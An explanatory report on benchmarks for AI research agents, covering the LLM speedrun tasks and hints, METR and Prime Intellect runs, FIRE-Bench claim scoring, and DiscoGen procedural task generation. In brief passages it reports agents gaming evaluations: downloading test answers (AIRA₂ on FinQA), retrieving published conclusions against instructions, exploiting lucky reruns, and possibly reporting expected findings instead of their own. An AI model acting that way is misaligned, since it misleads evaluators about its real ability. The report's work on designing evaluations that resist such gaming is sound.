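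The first program needed 45 minutes. By May 2025, 21 successive records had brought the time below three minutes, and METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes. Contestants publish their code, so the contest has left a history of small steps, each with a known result. Some steps introduced new research, while others changed a single number:

| Records | Main change | Time saved |
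|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) | 390 seconds |
| 11 to 12 | FlexAttention, a software tool that let the model read much longer passages | 130 seconds |
| 17 to 18 | A cap on the model's outputs lowered from 30 to 15 | 10 seconds |
| 20 to 21 | Smaller batches of training text | 3.5 seconds |

Developers later used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

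### One goal, nineteen tasks

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the steps between records into tasks. The agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The 21 records give 20 steps, but the researchers left out one whose gain came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The other 19 are variants of one high-level task, "make language model training faster", with the same hardware and measure of success.

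That measure is the fraction of speedup recovered:

fraction = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

Suppose the old program takes 300 seconds, the next record takes 240, and the agent's program takes 270. People saved 60 seconds and the agent saved 30, so the fraction is 30/60, or 0.5. An agent that beat the next record would score above 1, and one that slowed the program down would score below 0. RE-Bench's logarithmic scale would give 0.47 here, so the choice of scale hardly matters for steps of this size.

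Timing noise matters more. The first step saved 816 seconds, so a one-second error changes its score by about 0.001. The last step saved 3.5 seconds, so the same error changes its score by 0.28. The overall result is a plain average of the 19 scores, so the least precise tasks count as much as the most precise ones.

### Four levels of information

Each task comes with up to three hints about how people made the improvement:

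- **Level 0** gives no hint.
- **Level 1** is pseudocode, an outline of the changes in a form close to a program.
- **Level 2** is a text description of what changed and why it helped.
- **Level 3** is a short paper, with an introduction, a method and results.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the real code, and the researchers checked and edited them. Some mistakes remained, so an agent could follow a hint faithfully and still go wrong. For example, the text hint for the first step describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is 20%.

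The levels aren't numbered from hard to easy either. The instructions for the short papers were to include the pseudocode, so level 3 should contain most of level 1, plus a lot of other text the agent has to read.

### What the hints did

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025, running each combination of model, hint and search method three times. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With hints, averaging the published results over the five search methods gives:

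| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Short paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Combining hints helped DeepSeek-R1 a great deal and made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding text to the pseudocode usually lowered o3-mini's score, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model handles long prompts less well. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and broke the program, whereas without a hint it often left the code almost unchanged.

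The search method determines how the agent uses its 20 or so tries. In a flat search, every try starts from the original program. The other four methods build on earlier tries, and two of them also use some tries to repair broken programs. With a single hint, flat search did about as well as the rest. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered 0.24 with flat search and 0.46 with multi-AIDE, a method that develops and repairs several programs at once. The 0.46 was the best result in the study.

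The averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a minority of successful runs. When the researchers discarded the top and bottom quarters of the results, both averages fell almost to zero, below DeepSeek-R1's.

### The hardest steps

Agents recovered less of the speedup at later records. By then the program was more complicated, and a single record could combine several changes to attention, number formats and the optimizer. The later gains are also smaller, so an inefficient implementation that adds a few seconds can cancel them entirely.

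The step to FlexAttention was among the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini recovered only about a tenth of its speedup. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, perhaps too late for their training data, so Zhao and colleagues added its documentation to the prompt. Scores fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini, so missing knowledge was evidently not the only problem. METR cites this record as an example of a relatively shallow contribution, because the contestant mostly moved the program to an existing tool, which suggests that a step can take little originality and still be hard for an agent.

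In another experiment, o3-mini had to start each step from its own previous solution instead of the human one. Even with all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the speedup at the first step, 20% at the second and none at the third. When it started from the human program, it recovered about 60% at the second step. The ordinary benchmark is much easier than carrying out the whole series because it gives the agent a working program at every step.

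### When a hint lowers the score

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in InnovatorBench, which has 20 tasks in six areas of language model research. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to the baseline and 80 to the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks with and without a hint that gave away the reference solution:

| Area | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
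| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

The hint helped in the two areas where the agent had to design what a model should learn from, such as the reward it gets for a good answer. Wu and colleagues describe these areas as more exploratory, and the hint let the agent skip the exploration and concentrate on reproducing a known solution. In the data tasks, the agent tried to copy a solution that it couldn't code correctly and did worse than with the simpler method it had chosen itself. With only about three tasks in each area, one failed run can change an area's average a lot, but the hint lowered the score in four of the six areas.

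### Having an idea and carrying it out

An agent without a hint has to find an improvement and implement it. A good hint supplies the improvement, so any remaining shortfall comes mostly from the implementation. Even at its best, o3-mini missed 54% of the speedup after reading a description of the improvement in three forms. Fable 5 had the same problem in InnovationEval, where it fell short of SDPO even though it had the paper.

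People who enter the speedrun describe nearly the opposite problem. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contestants, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed and could usually execute a good idea quickly. One record took 25 hours, about 20 of which went into exploration. A hint would have saved the contestants most of this work, but the 2025 agents still had most of the work left to do after receiving one.

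Subtracting the score without a hint from the score with one doesn't measure the value of the idea. In the InnovatorBench results, for example, the difference was negative in most areas. A hint also changes what the agent attempts, and may push it from an easy improvement to a better one that it can't manage.

Comparing pseudocode with text looks more promising, because both describe the same idea but pseudocode leaves less programming to the model. For o3-mini, pseudocode doubled the score. The difficulty of turning an idea into code may not fully explain this, because o3-mini did even worse with the short papers, which were also supposed to include pseudocode. The length and clarity of the hint seem to matter as well.

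Hints also remove the choice between ideas, because every hint describes a change that worked. Without hints, a researcher has to decide which of many plausible changes to test. A speedup also doesn't prove that the agent used the hint, because the agent may have found a different improvement. To check this, Zhao and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human code. Programs closer to the human solution tended to be faster, but the correlation was modest.

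### Models that remember the records

Every record in the benchmark is public, along with its code and an explanation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training. The models they tested still scored low, so any memory of the records was of limited use.

Newer models have memorized more of the speedrun. In runs that started from record 12, METR found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named the central idea of record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention the contest, but made changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24. For models like these, the level without hints no longer tests whether they can find an idea, because what they have memorized already acts as a hint.

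Even if the records were kept out of a model's training data, the model could know most of the techniques in the benchmark from ordinary research papers. METR's history of the contest classifies most of the first 20 records as ideas that contestants imported or adapted from elsewhere. Muon was the only one of the 20 to originate in the speedrun. A third of the later records were new inventions, so tasks made from them would test originality better.

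### Starting from the latest record

An evaluator can avoid the known answers by asking agents to improve on the current record. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, did this with OpenAI's o3. Their system tried about 900 programs and cut the August 2025 record from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing some of the model's weights in a less precise number format. Choosing the fastest of so many programs favours those that ran quickly by chance, but the improvement was about as large as those humans were making at that stage.

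By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents working with people. One of these agents, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the program silently ignore one of its settings. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a state-of-the-art training speed from a system that proposes and tests its own ideas. These results show what agents can contribute, but the record list doesn't include failed attempts or the amount of human guidance.

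In controlled runs, METR started six models from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds, and allowed each up to $10,000 and five days. None of the models showed any knowledge of later records when asked. When METR timed the solutions again, Opus 4.8 had cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, or roughly one second each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared on retesting.

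METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. Above that budget, people make more progress for the same money. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

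The speedrun's maintainer judged roughly 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5's best idea was a faster way to load the training data, which it found by measuring where the program spent its time. METR classified most of the human speedup as shallow or moderate too, so small adjustments are a normal part of this contest.

### The strongest models of 2026

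Newer models have done much better on a related track, where contestants try to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps and may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect reports the share of this gap that each model closed, which is the fraction of speedup recovered with steps in place of seconds. The 24-hour shares below use the same formula:

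| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at best | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's final lead is partly due to a longer run. After 24 hours, it was 35 training steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so these are best-case results. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

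Prime Intellect's rules made it hard to benefit from lucky reruns, as Fable 5 had tried to do in InnovationEval. A new record needed eight runs with fixed random starting points, and their average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

Most of the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, kept small gains that might add up, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. A benchmark that supplies the winning idea as a hint would not measure much of this skill.

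Access to other people's work may also make a large difference. In an earlier experiment with internet access, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps. Prime Intellect later cut off the internet, partly because it suspected that these agents had concentrated too much on existing submissions. Without internet access, GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234 steps. The earlier agents also had two weeks and made about 10,000 runs between them, so the difference can't be attributed to internet access alone.

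None of these 2026 experiments used the nineteen tasks or their hints, so they don't show how well current models carry out an idea that someone else supplies. People have kept setting speedrun records since number 78, so an evaluator could test this by writing hints for the newer records and giving them to models that finished training before those records appeared.

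## FIRE-Bench: withholding the experimental design

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a research question from a published machine learning study, usually about how language models behave, and withholds the experiment that answered it. The agent designs and runs its own experiment and writes a conclusion, which the evaluators compare with the published finding. The agent has no score to improve, whereas in the speedrun benchmark even an agent without hints can time its program to see whether a change helped.

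### Turning a paper into a tree

Wang and colleagues break each paper into a research-problem tree. The root is the paper's broadest question, with narrower questions below it. Each leaf is a fully specified experiment with a dataset, a method, a measure, and a figure or table that reports the result. GPT-5 Pro extracts the tree from the text. Human annotators rated five trees on five criteria, such as completeness, and the average score on each criterion was between 4.8 and 5 out of 5.

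To make a task, the researchers pick a leaf that holds one of the paper's main findings and give the agent the question one level above it. The agent also receives the datasets and the measure, but not the procedure or the result. One of the simplest tasks comes from "Lost in the Middle", a study of how language models use long inputs:

| Part of the tree | Content |
|---|---|
| Root | Do language models use information equally well anywhere in a long input? |
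| Question for the agent | How does accuracy depend on the position of the relevant information? |
| Target experiment | Give models 10, 20 or 30 documents, one of which contains the answer, and change that document's position |
| Hidden finding | Accuracy follows a U-shape, highest at the beginning and end and lowest in the middle |

The agent still works within limits. For example, in a task about whether models can correct their own reasoning, the instructions specify two models, three datasets and the metric, and allow 300 calls to each model. The agent has to decide how to ask for corrections, how many rounds to run and what to compare the corrections with.

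### Moving up or down the tree

Starting from the root would be harder, because the agent would first have to decide what kind of test to run. According to the tree on Wang and colleagues' website, the original researchers also tested retrieval from long lists of keys and compared different model architectures. A good study of the root question might not resemble any of this work, so the published findings would be a poor standard for grading it.

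Starting from the leaf would be easier, since the agent would only have to carry out a specified experiment. That is close to the reproduction tasks in Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, which its developers have declared solved.

Wang and colleagues used only one level per paper, so their results can't show how much difficulty the missing design adds. An evaluator could measure this by testing an agent on the same paper twice, once given the leaf and once given the question above it. An agent that found the U-shape only when given the leaf would evidently struggle with design.

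Some questions also give away part of the answer. One is whether adding more AI-generated detail to simulated people "systematically" worsens the simulation, which it does. The four agents' average scores on this task were between 59 and 89 out of 100. Leading questions don't guarantee good scores, though. Two agents scored zero in every run when asked whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for certain racial groups.

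### The papers

Each of the 30 core tasks comes from a different paper on language model behaviour, and most of these papers appeared at leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Wang and colleagues chose papers whose data and models were public, whose main experiments could run within a day on modest hardware, and whose findings were specific enough to check. They later added ten tasks, five on computer vision and five on the analysis of neural networks. They have also released trees for another 60 papers but have not run any agents on them.

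These limits kept most runs under an hour and average model fees under a dollar per task. They also exclude research that requires training a large model or weeks of follow-up experiments.

### Scoring a conclusion claim by claim

A language model, GPT-5.2, splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into small claims that are each either right or wrong. It then judges which of the agent's claims the published ones support. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

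F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the published finding contains three claims: accuracy is high at the beginning, high at the end and low in the middle. An agent makes four claims, correctly reporting the high start and the low middle but also saying that the end is no better than the middle and that larger models are immune to the effect. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57, or 57 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. The score penalizes both adding many speculative claims, which lowers precision, and reporting only the safest result, which lowers recall.

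To check the automated scoring, a person and the software separately split a sample of agents' conclusions into claims. Against the person's list, the software had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. In one conclusion about self-correction, for example, the person listed five claims and the software found four of them. The check covers only this splitting, not GPT-5.2's judgments of whether claims match the published finding, which determine an agent's score.

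The check was also lenient. In one "Lost in the Middle" run, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 53% of questions correctly when the relevant document was among the first five, 43% when it was in the middle five and 45% when it was in the last five. The person listed a mild recovery at the end among the agent's claims, while the software instead listed a recommendation to put important content first. The annotators counted these as the same claim and gave the software a perfect score, even though the recovery is half of the U-shape.

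Using a published finding as the answer key can also penalize an agent for being careful. In that run, the agent reported that the difference between the middle and the end was not statistically significant. If it had left out the recovery for that reason, its recall would have been lower.

### The agents' scores

Wang and colleagues ran four agents three times on each core task, mainly in August 2025. Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds built by the model developers, and OpenHands is open source.

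| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

The order of the top two is uncertain, because Claude Code's lead in a task-by-task comparison is 4.8 points with a standard error of about 4.3. On the ten additional tasks, which Claude Code did not attempt, Codex averaged 30.2, OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 23.4, and OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged 13.3. The GPT-5 version exceeded a one-hour limit on three of the five neural network tasks, while Codex finished the same tasks in time.

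Scores varied widely between runs of the same task. Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1 on a task about whether models can tell when they are being tested. On a scale from 0 to 100, those figures require two perfect runs and one zero. OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 57.0 on "Lost in the Middle" with a standard deviation of 40.5, which fits one zero and two scores of about 86. A user without an answer key could not easily tell which of the three conclusions to believe.

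Best-of-k scoring makes agents look much stronger. In *PrimeScientist*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 12 FIRE-Bench tasks. A single run averaged 31, but the best of about 27 attempts averaged 70, and a more selective search reached 77 with about 13 attempts. These searches used the F1 score to choose what to try next, so each attempt gave the agent information about the hidden answer. The single-run figure is therefore a better guide to independent research.

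### Planning errors and coding errors

For every wrong or missing claim, a language model read the agent's log and the original paper and proposed where the agent had first gone wrong. Wang and colleagues then reviewed each proposal. On their website, they attribute 73.6% of the errors to planning, 17.8% to analysing the results, 5.6% to running the experiment and 3.0% to writing the code.

In one analysis error, on "Lost in the Middle", an agent ran a suitable experiment but concluded that accuracy simply fell at later positions, missing the slight recovery at the end. The researchers' main example of poor planning is the task about race and medical costs. The original study removed every sign of a patient's race from the medical notes and then added a single racial label. According to Wang and colleagues, every agent skipped the removal, so other clues to race remained in the text.

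However, one agent's report in the paper's appendix describes removing the racial cues before adding labels. In that run, only 182 of 500 replies from GPT-3.5 were usable, and the agent found no significant difference between groups. This result may not reflect a planning error, since poor execution could have hidden a real effect, or the finding may not have held for the version of GPT-3.5 that the agent tested.

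The classification method also favours planning as an explanation. It counts any method that differs from the original as a planning error, and its instructions tell the language model to check for planning errors before faulty analysis. The 73.6% figure is therefore probably too high. The small share of coding errors is more convincing, but it applies only to the core tasks. On the neural network tasks, which need more computation, coding and execution were the main problem.

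An agent might also lose points for a valid discovery that the original researchers missed. Wang and colleagues found this uncommon. Plausible alternative conclusions made up 4.5% to 10.9% of each agent's incorrect claims, and most of the others contradicted the published finding or were irrelevant.

### Comparing papers from before and after the training cutoff

Every source paper is public, so a model might have memorized its conclusion during training. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on papers that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. But papers from different years can differ greatly in difficulty, unlike the items in a matched rewrite. If the older papers happened to address simpler questions, agents would score higher on them even without memorization.

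The researchers therefore graded each task's difficulty without using the agents' scores. They gave it one to three points on each of three features:

- **Breaking down the problem**, from a single direct test to a study with several stages.
- **Ruling out other explanations**, from a simple comparison to carefully designed controls.
- **Analysing the results**, from one standard measure to complex estimates and robustness checks.

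A total of 3 or 4 is easy, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 to 9 is hard. "Lost in the Middle" has a total of 3, and the task about race and medical costs has a total of 8. The agents' scores fell steadily from easy to hard, which suggests that the grades reflect real differences in difficulty.

Wang and colleagues then compared older and newer papers within each grade for the two OpenHands agents. They took the cutoff as 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. The table gives average F1 scores, with the number of papers in brackets:

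| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The models did not do consistently better on older papers. On the hard tasks, both did better on newer papers, but each did much better on older papers in one other grade. Adding the ten extra tasks did not change the overall pattern.

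GPT-5 averages about 44 on older papers and 30 on newer ones, but this gap is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because six of the seven easy papers are older. If both groups had the same mix of difficulty grades as the whole benchmark, the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 7. For o4-mini, the same adjustment removes a gap of 2 points.

Wang and colleagues call the test coarse because the cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the developers knows what is in the training data, and each group contains few papers. GPT-5's remaining gap of 7 points has a standard error of roughly 7, so the true advantage for older papers could be anywhere from zero to 20 points. The o4-mini comparison also counts only two of the seven easy papers as older than June 2024, although preprints of at least four were online by then. Some of its "new" papers may therefore have been in the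 training data.

### Findings that a model can look up or guess

Even a much larger comparison could miss answers found online, because the agents had web access during their runs and could have looked up new papers as easily as old ones. Wang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no agent doing this. But instructions alone are weak protection. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) cites an evaluation in which agents retrieved the published conclusion after being told not to. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) found that models without web access solved at most 7 of 40 research problems that people had already solved, and that live web access turned the exercise into a search for existing solutions.

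A model may also guess a finding it has never seen. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training cutoff. It reported not knowing 85% of the findings. Among papers that found an effect, it still predicted the effect's direction and statistical significance correctly 83% of the time. It was correct on only 16% of the papers that found no effect, because it usually predicted one. A model could similarly guess the U-shape in "Lost in the Middle" from the well-known fact that people best remember the beginning and end of a list.

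Equal scores before and after the cutoff could therefore reflect real research, good guessing or both. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that remembers a paper must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the F1 score depends only on the final claims, so an agent could run a poor experiment and report the conclusion it expected. The agent that found no racial difference in medical costs did not do this, since it reported its own result instead of the published one.

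The comparison is some evidence that the agents' scores don't come mostly from remembering the source papers. But like a matched rewrite, it can hardly detect familiarity with this type of research, and most of the core tasks are of one type, in which the agent changes a language model's input and measures how its answers change. Exposure to the answer may also not be enough to reproduce a result, since models that had probably memorised the method in the SDPO task still failed to match its published performance.

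Running each task with and without data would measure how much guessing contributes to scores. Li and colleagues did this with eight models on 25 biomedical tasks, after removing findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted. The models passed 24% to 51% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone and 56% to 95% when they could analyse data. FIRE-Bench has no such control. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a rediscovered finding counts only if the agent's report includes evidence for it. An agent that guessed the U-shape would then get no credit until its own measurements showed one.

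## DiscoGen: generating research tasks from interchangeable parts

Every new FIRE-Bench task needs a suitable published paper, so its answer is already public. DiscoGen is a program that assembles research tasks from interchangeable parts, so it can produce new ones on demand. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it for one kind of research, in which an agent writes all or part of a machine learning algorithm, and describe it in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*.

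Procedural generation comes from video games and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Software creates each level of a game from a few settings, instead of people designing them by hand. Constantly giving a model new levels forces it to learn the game, because it can't do well just by learning a fixed set of levels. Researchers have used this method to generate simple grid mazes, physics puzzles and three-dimensional worlds. With DiscoGen, Goldie and colleagues apply it to research agents, mainly to provide enough tasks for improving them. They also built DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents.

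### The settings of one task

A short configuration file defines each task. In the paper's example, the research agent writes part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a small neural network, the "player", to score highly in simulated environments.

| Setting | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Field | On-policy reinforcement learning | The player learns only from experience that it collects itself |
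| Editable parts | Loss and network | The agent must write these two |
| Fixed parts | Optimizer, training loop, learning target, activation function | Standard versions stay in place |
| Meta-train datasets | Ant and Freeway | The agent can experiment on a simulated robot and a simple Atari-style game |
| Meta-test datasets | Pusher and Craftax | DiscoGen judges the algorithm on another robot and a survival game |
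| Backend | Recurrent | The player's network carries a memory from one step to the next |
| Objective | Performance | The highest score wins |
| Starting code | Empty | Each editable file lists inputs and outputs but contains no logic |

Here "dataset" includes simulated environments. The other two objectives are to reach a set share of the baseline's score using the least energy or the least time. The editable parts can be provided as working baseline versions instead of empty files.

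The agent can write extra functions and import other software. If only one editable part uses another, the agent can also change how the two connect, which allows designs that the standard code would not accept.

### Testing the algorithm on hidden datasets

DiscoGen builds the task in two stages:

1. It creates the files for Ant and Freeway, a script that trains a player on each, and a description of the task.
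2. The agent edits the loss and network, trains players, reads their scores and tries again until it submits or runs out of time or actions.
3. DiscoGen keeps the two edited parts and rebuilds everything else from scratch, this time for Pusher and Craftax.
4. It trains new players with the agent's algorithm and scores them.

The agent can't find or train on the meta-test data during its run, because the files don't exist yet and the task description doesn't name the datasets. AIRA₂ got its perfect FinQA score by downloading the answers to a test it knew about, which would be much harder here. Rebuilding the files also undoes any changes the agent made to the scoring code.

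The two-stage design also changes what the score measures. MLE-bench scores one trained model on more data from the same competition. DiscoGen discards the trained models and tests whether the algorithm can train good new models on other data. *DiscoBench An Open Ended Benchmark For Algorithm Discovery* gives the example of an agent that develops an algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The algorithm is then evaluated on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied.

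Suppose an agent tries 40 loss functions on CIFAR-10 and keeps the best. Even if that loss works only for ten-class problems, a classifier trained with it may do well on unseen CIFAR-10 pictures, because they belong to the same ten classes. Trying the loss on a dataset with a hundred classes can expose the weakness.

### Counting the tasks

The number of possible tasks in a field depends on its number of editable parts (m), datasets (d) and backends (b).

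Each part is either editable or fixed, which gives 2^m combinations. At least one part must be editable, leaving 2^m − 1.

Each of the d datasets can be meta-train, meta-test or unused, which gives 3^d arrangements. A valid task needs at least one meta-train dataset and one meta-test dataset. Of the 3^d arrangements, 2^d have no meta-train dataset and 2^d have no meta-test dataset. The arrangement in which every dataset is unused belongs to both groups, so subtracting both removes it twice, and it has to be added back once. The number of valid arrangements is 3^d − 2 × 2^d + 1, or 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1.

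With three objectives and two kinds of starting code, the total is

N = 6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

In greenhouse gas prediction, the agent can edit the model and how the program prepares its data, so m = 2. There are four datasets, one each for carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur hexafluoride, and one backend. The parts give 2² − 1 = 3 combinations and the datasets give 81 − 32 + 1 = 50, so N = 6 × 1 × 3 × 50 = 900.

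Adding a fifth gas would raise the total to 3,240, and adding a third editable part instead would raise it to 2,100. Either addition is much less work than writing hundreds of tasks by hand. One of the 14 fields, model unlearning (making a language model forget specific information), has its own version of the formula because each dataset can also be paired with any of 13 language models.

### Why 99 billion tasks are not 99 billion measurements

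Adding up all 14 fields gives 99,299,115,384 tasks, nearly all of them from one field:

| Field | Parts | Datasets | Backends | Tasks | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent on-policy reinforcement learning | 6 | 17 | 2 | 97.4 billion | 98.1% |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 6 | 13 | 3 | 1.8 billion | 1.8% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 6 | 11 | 1 | 65 million | 0.07% |
| Image classification | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1.7 million | 0.002% |
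| Greenhouse gas prediction | 2 | 4 | 1 | 900 | Almost none |

The first field has so many tasks because it includes 17 environments, and each extra dataset roughly triples the count. If tasks were drawn at random from the full list, on average 98 out of 100 would involve training several players at once. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing a field, with each equally likely, and then a task within it.

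Many tasks within a field are also nearly identical. Two tasks might require the same loss function and differ only in whether one of the 17 environments is hidden or unused. As in AutoExperiment, the huge number of tasks comes from recombining a much smaller set of components, here only 60 editable parts and 97 datasets, counting each field separately.

Goldie and colleagues tested whether the tasks were redundant by ranking three language models and the unedited baseline on a sample of tasks, then comparing the rankings from each pair of tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means opposite orders. The average correlation was about 0.4, which they consider high enough to show a real signal and low enough to show that the tasks differ.

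A correlation of 0.4 also limits how much each additional task can add to an overall ranking. If every pair of tasks correlated at exactly 0.4, the average score on ten tasks would correlate at about 0.93 with the average over an unlimited number of tasks. With 60 tasks, the correlation would be about 0.99. Further tasks would barely change the overall ranking, though they could still reveal particular strengths and weaknesses.

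The 0.4 figure is uncertain because there were only four competitors. Two random orderings of four have a correlation of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Each model also had only three successful runs per task, so luck could change the order. The researchers found that the pattern of correlations on meta-train datasets largely disappeared on meta-test datasets. They took this as evidence that the tasks are diverse, but noise could produce the same result. Rerunning the same tasks would help separate the two explanations, since a ranking that changed between repeats would be mostly noise.

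### Success with one part and with every part

For each field, DiscoBench has a separate task for editing each editable part alone, and one task for editing all of them together. That makes 60 single-part tasks and at most 14 full ones. Within a field, both kinds of task use the same meta-train and meta-test datasets, so differences in data don't affect the comparison between them.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open models in the same scaffold. Each model attempted every task three times. A run could last up to 24 hours and use up to 80 actions on a single-part task or 100 on a full one. Almost all the tasks started from empty files. A run counted as successful if it produced a valid solution, even one that performed badly.

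| Model | One part open | Every part open | At least one success in three, one part | At least one success in three, every part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 89.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 82.1% | 26.5% |
| Devstral2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 79.7% | 46.2% |

GPT-OSS 120B and Devstral2 had similar overall success rates (52.0% and 52.4%), but GPT-OSS 120B succeeded less than half as often on full tasks. It did slightly better on single parts, though that difference could be due to chance.

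Agents often failed a task in one run but succeeded in another. Still, some tasks were much harder for DeepSeek-V3.2 than others. If it had the same 71.3% chance of success on every single-part task, it would have succeeded at least once in three tries on about 98% of them, but it did so on only 89%.

Agents did better on the full tasks than their single-part results would predict. Fields have between one and seven parts, and if DeepSeek-V3.2 completed each part independently 71.3% of the time, it would complete a whole field about 28% of the time on average. It actually did so 40.5% of the time. Devstral2 also did much better than the same calculation predicts, while GPT-OSS 120B did only slightly better. The likely reason is that an agent that can work with a field's code tends to complete all its parts, while an agent that can't work with the code fails at most of them. The 20 extra actions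 may also have helped.

### The sweep over every combination

To examine difficulty more closely, Goldie and colleagues ran all 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations of editable parts in on-policy reinforcement learning, using the same datasets each time. Every model's success rate fell as the number of editable parts increased.

On the *DiscoGen* project website, Goldie, Wang and colleagues give figures for a smaller sweep over four parts. The last two columns below show simple predictions for comparison. The first prediction assumes that all four parts are equally hard and independent, and the second assumes that one part is impossible and the others always work.

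| Parts open | Combinations | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal, independent parts | One impossible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75.0% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 47.2% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 8.3% | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0% | 32% | 0% |

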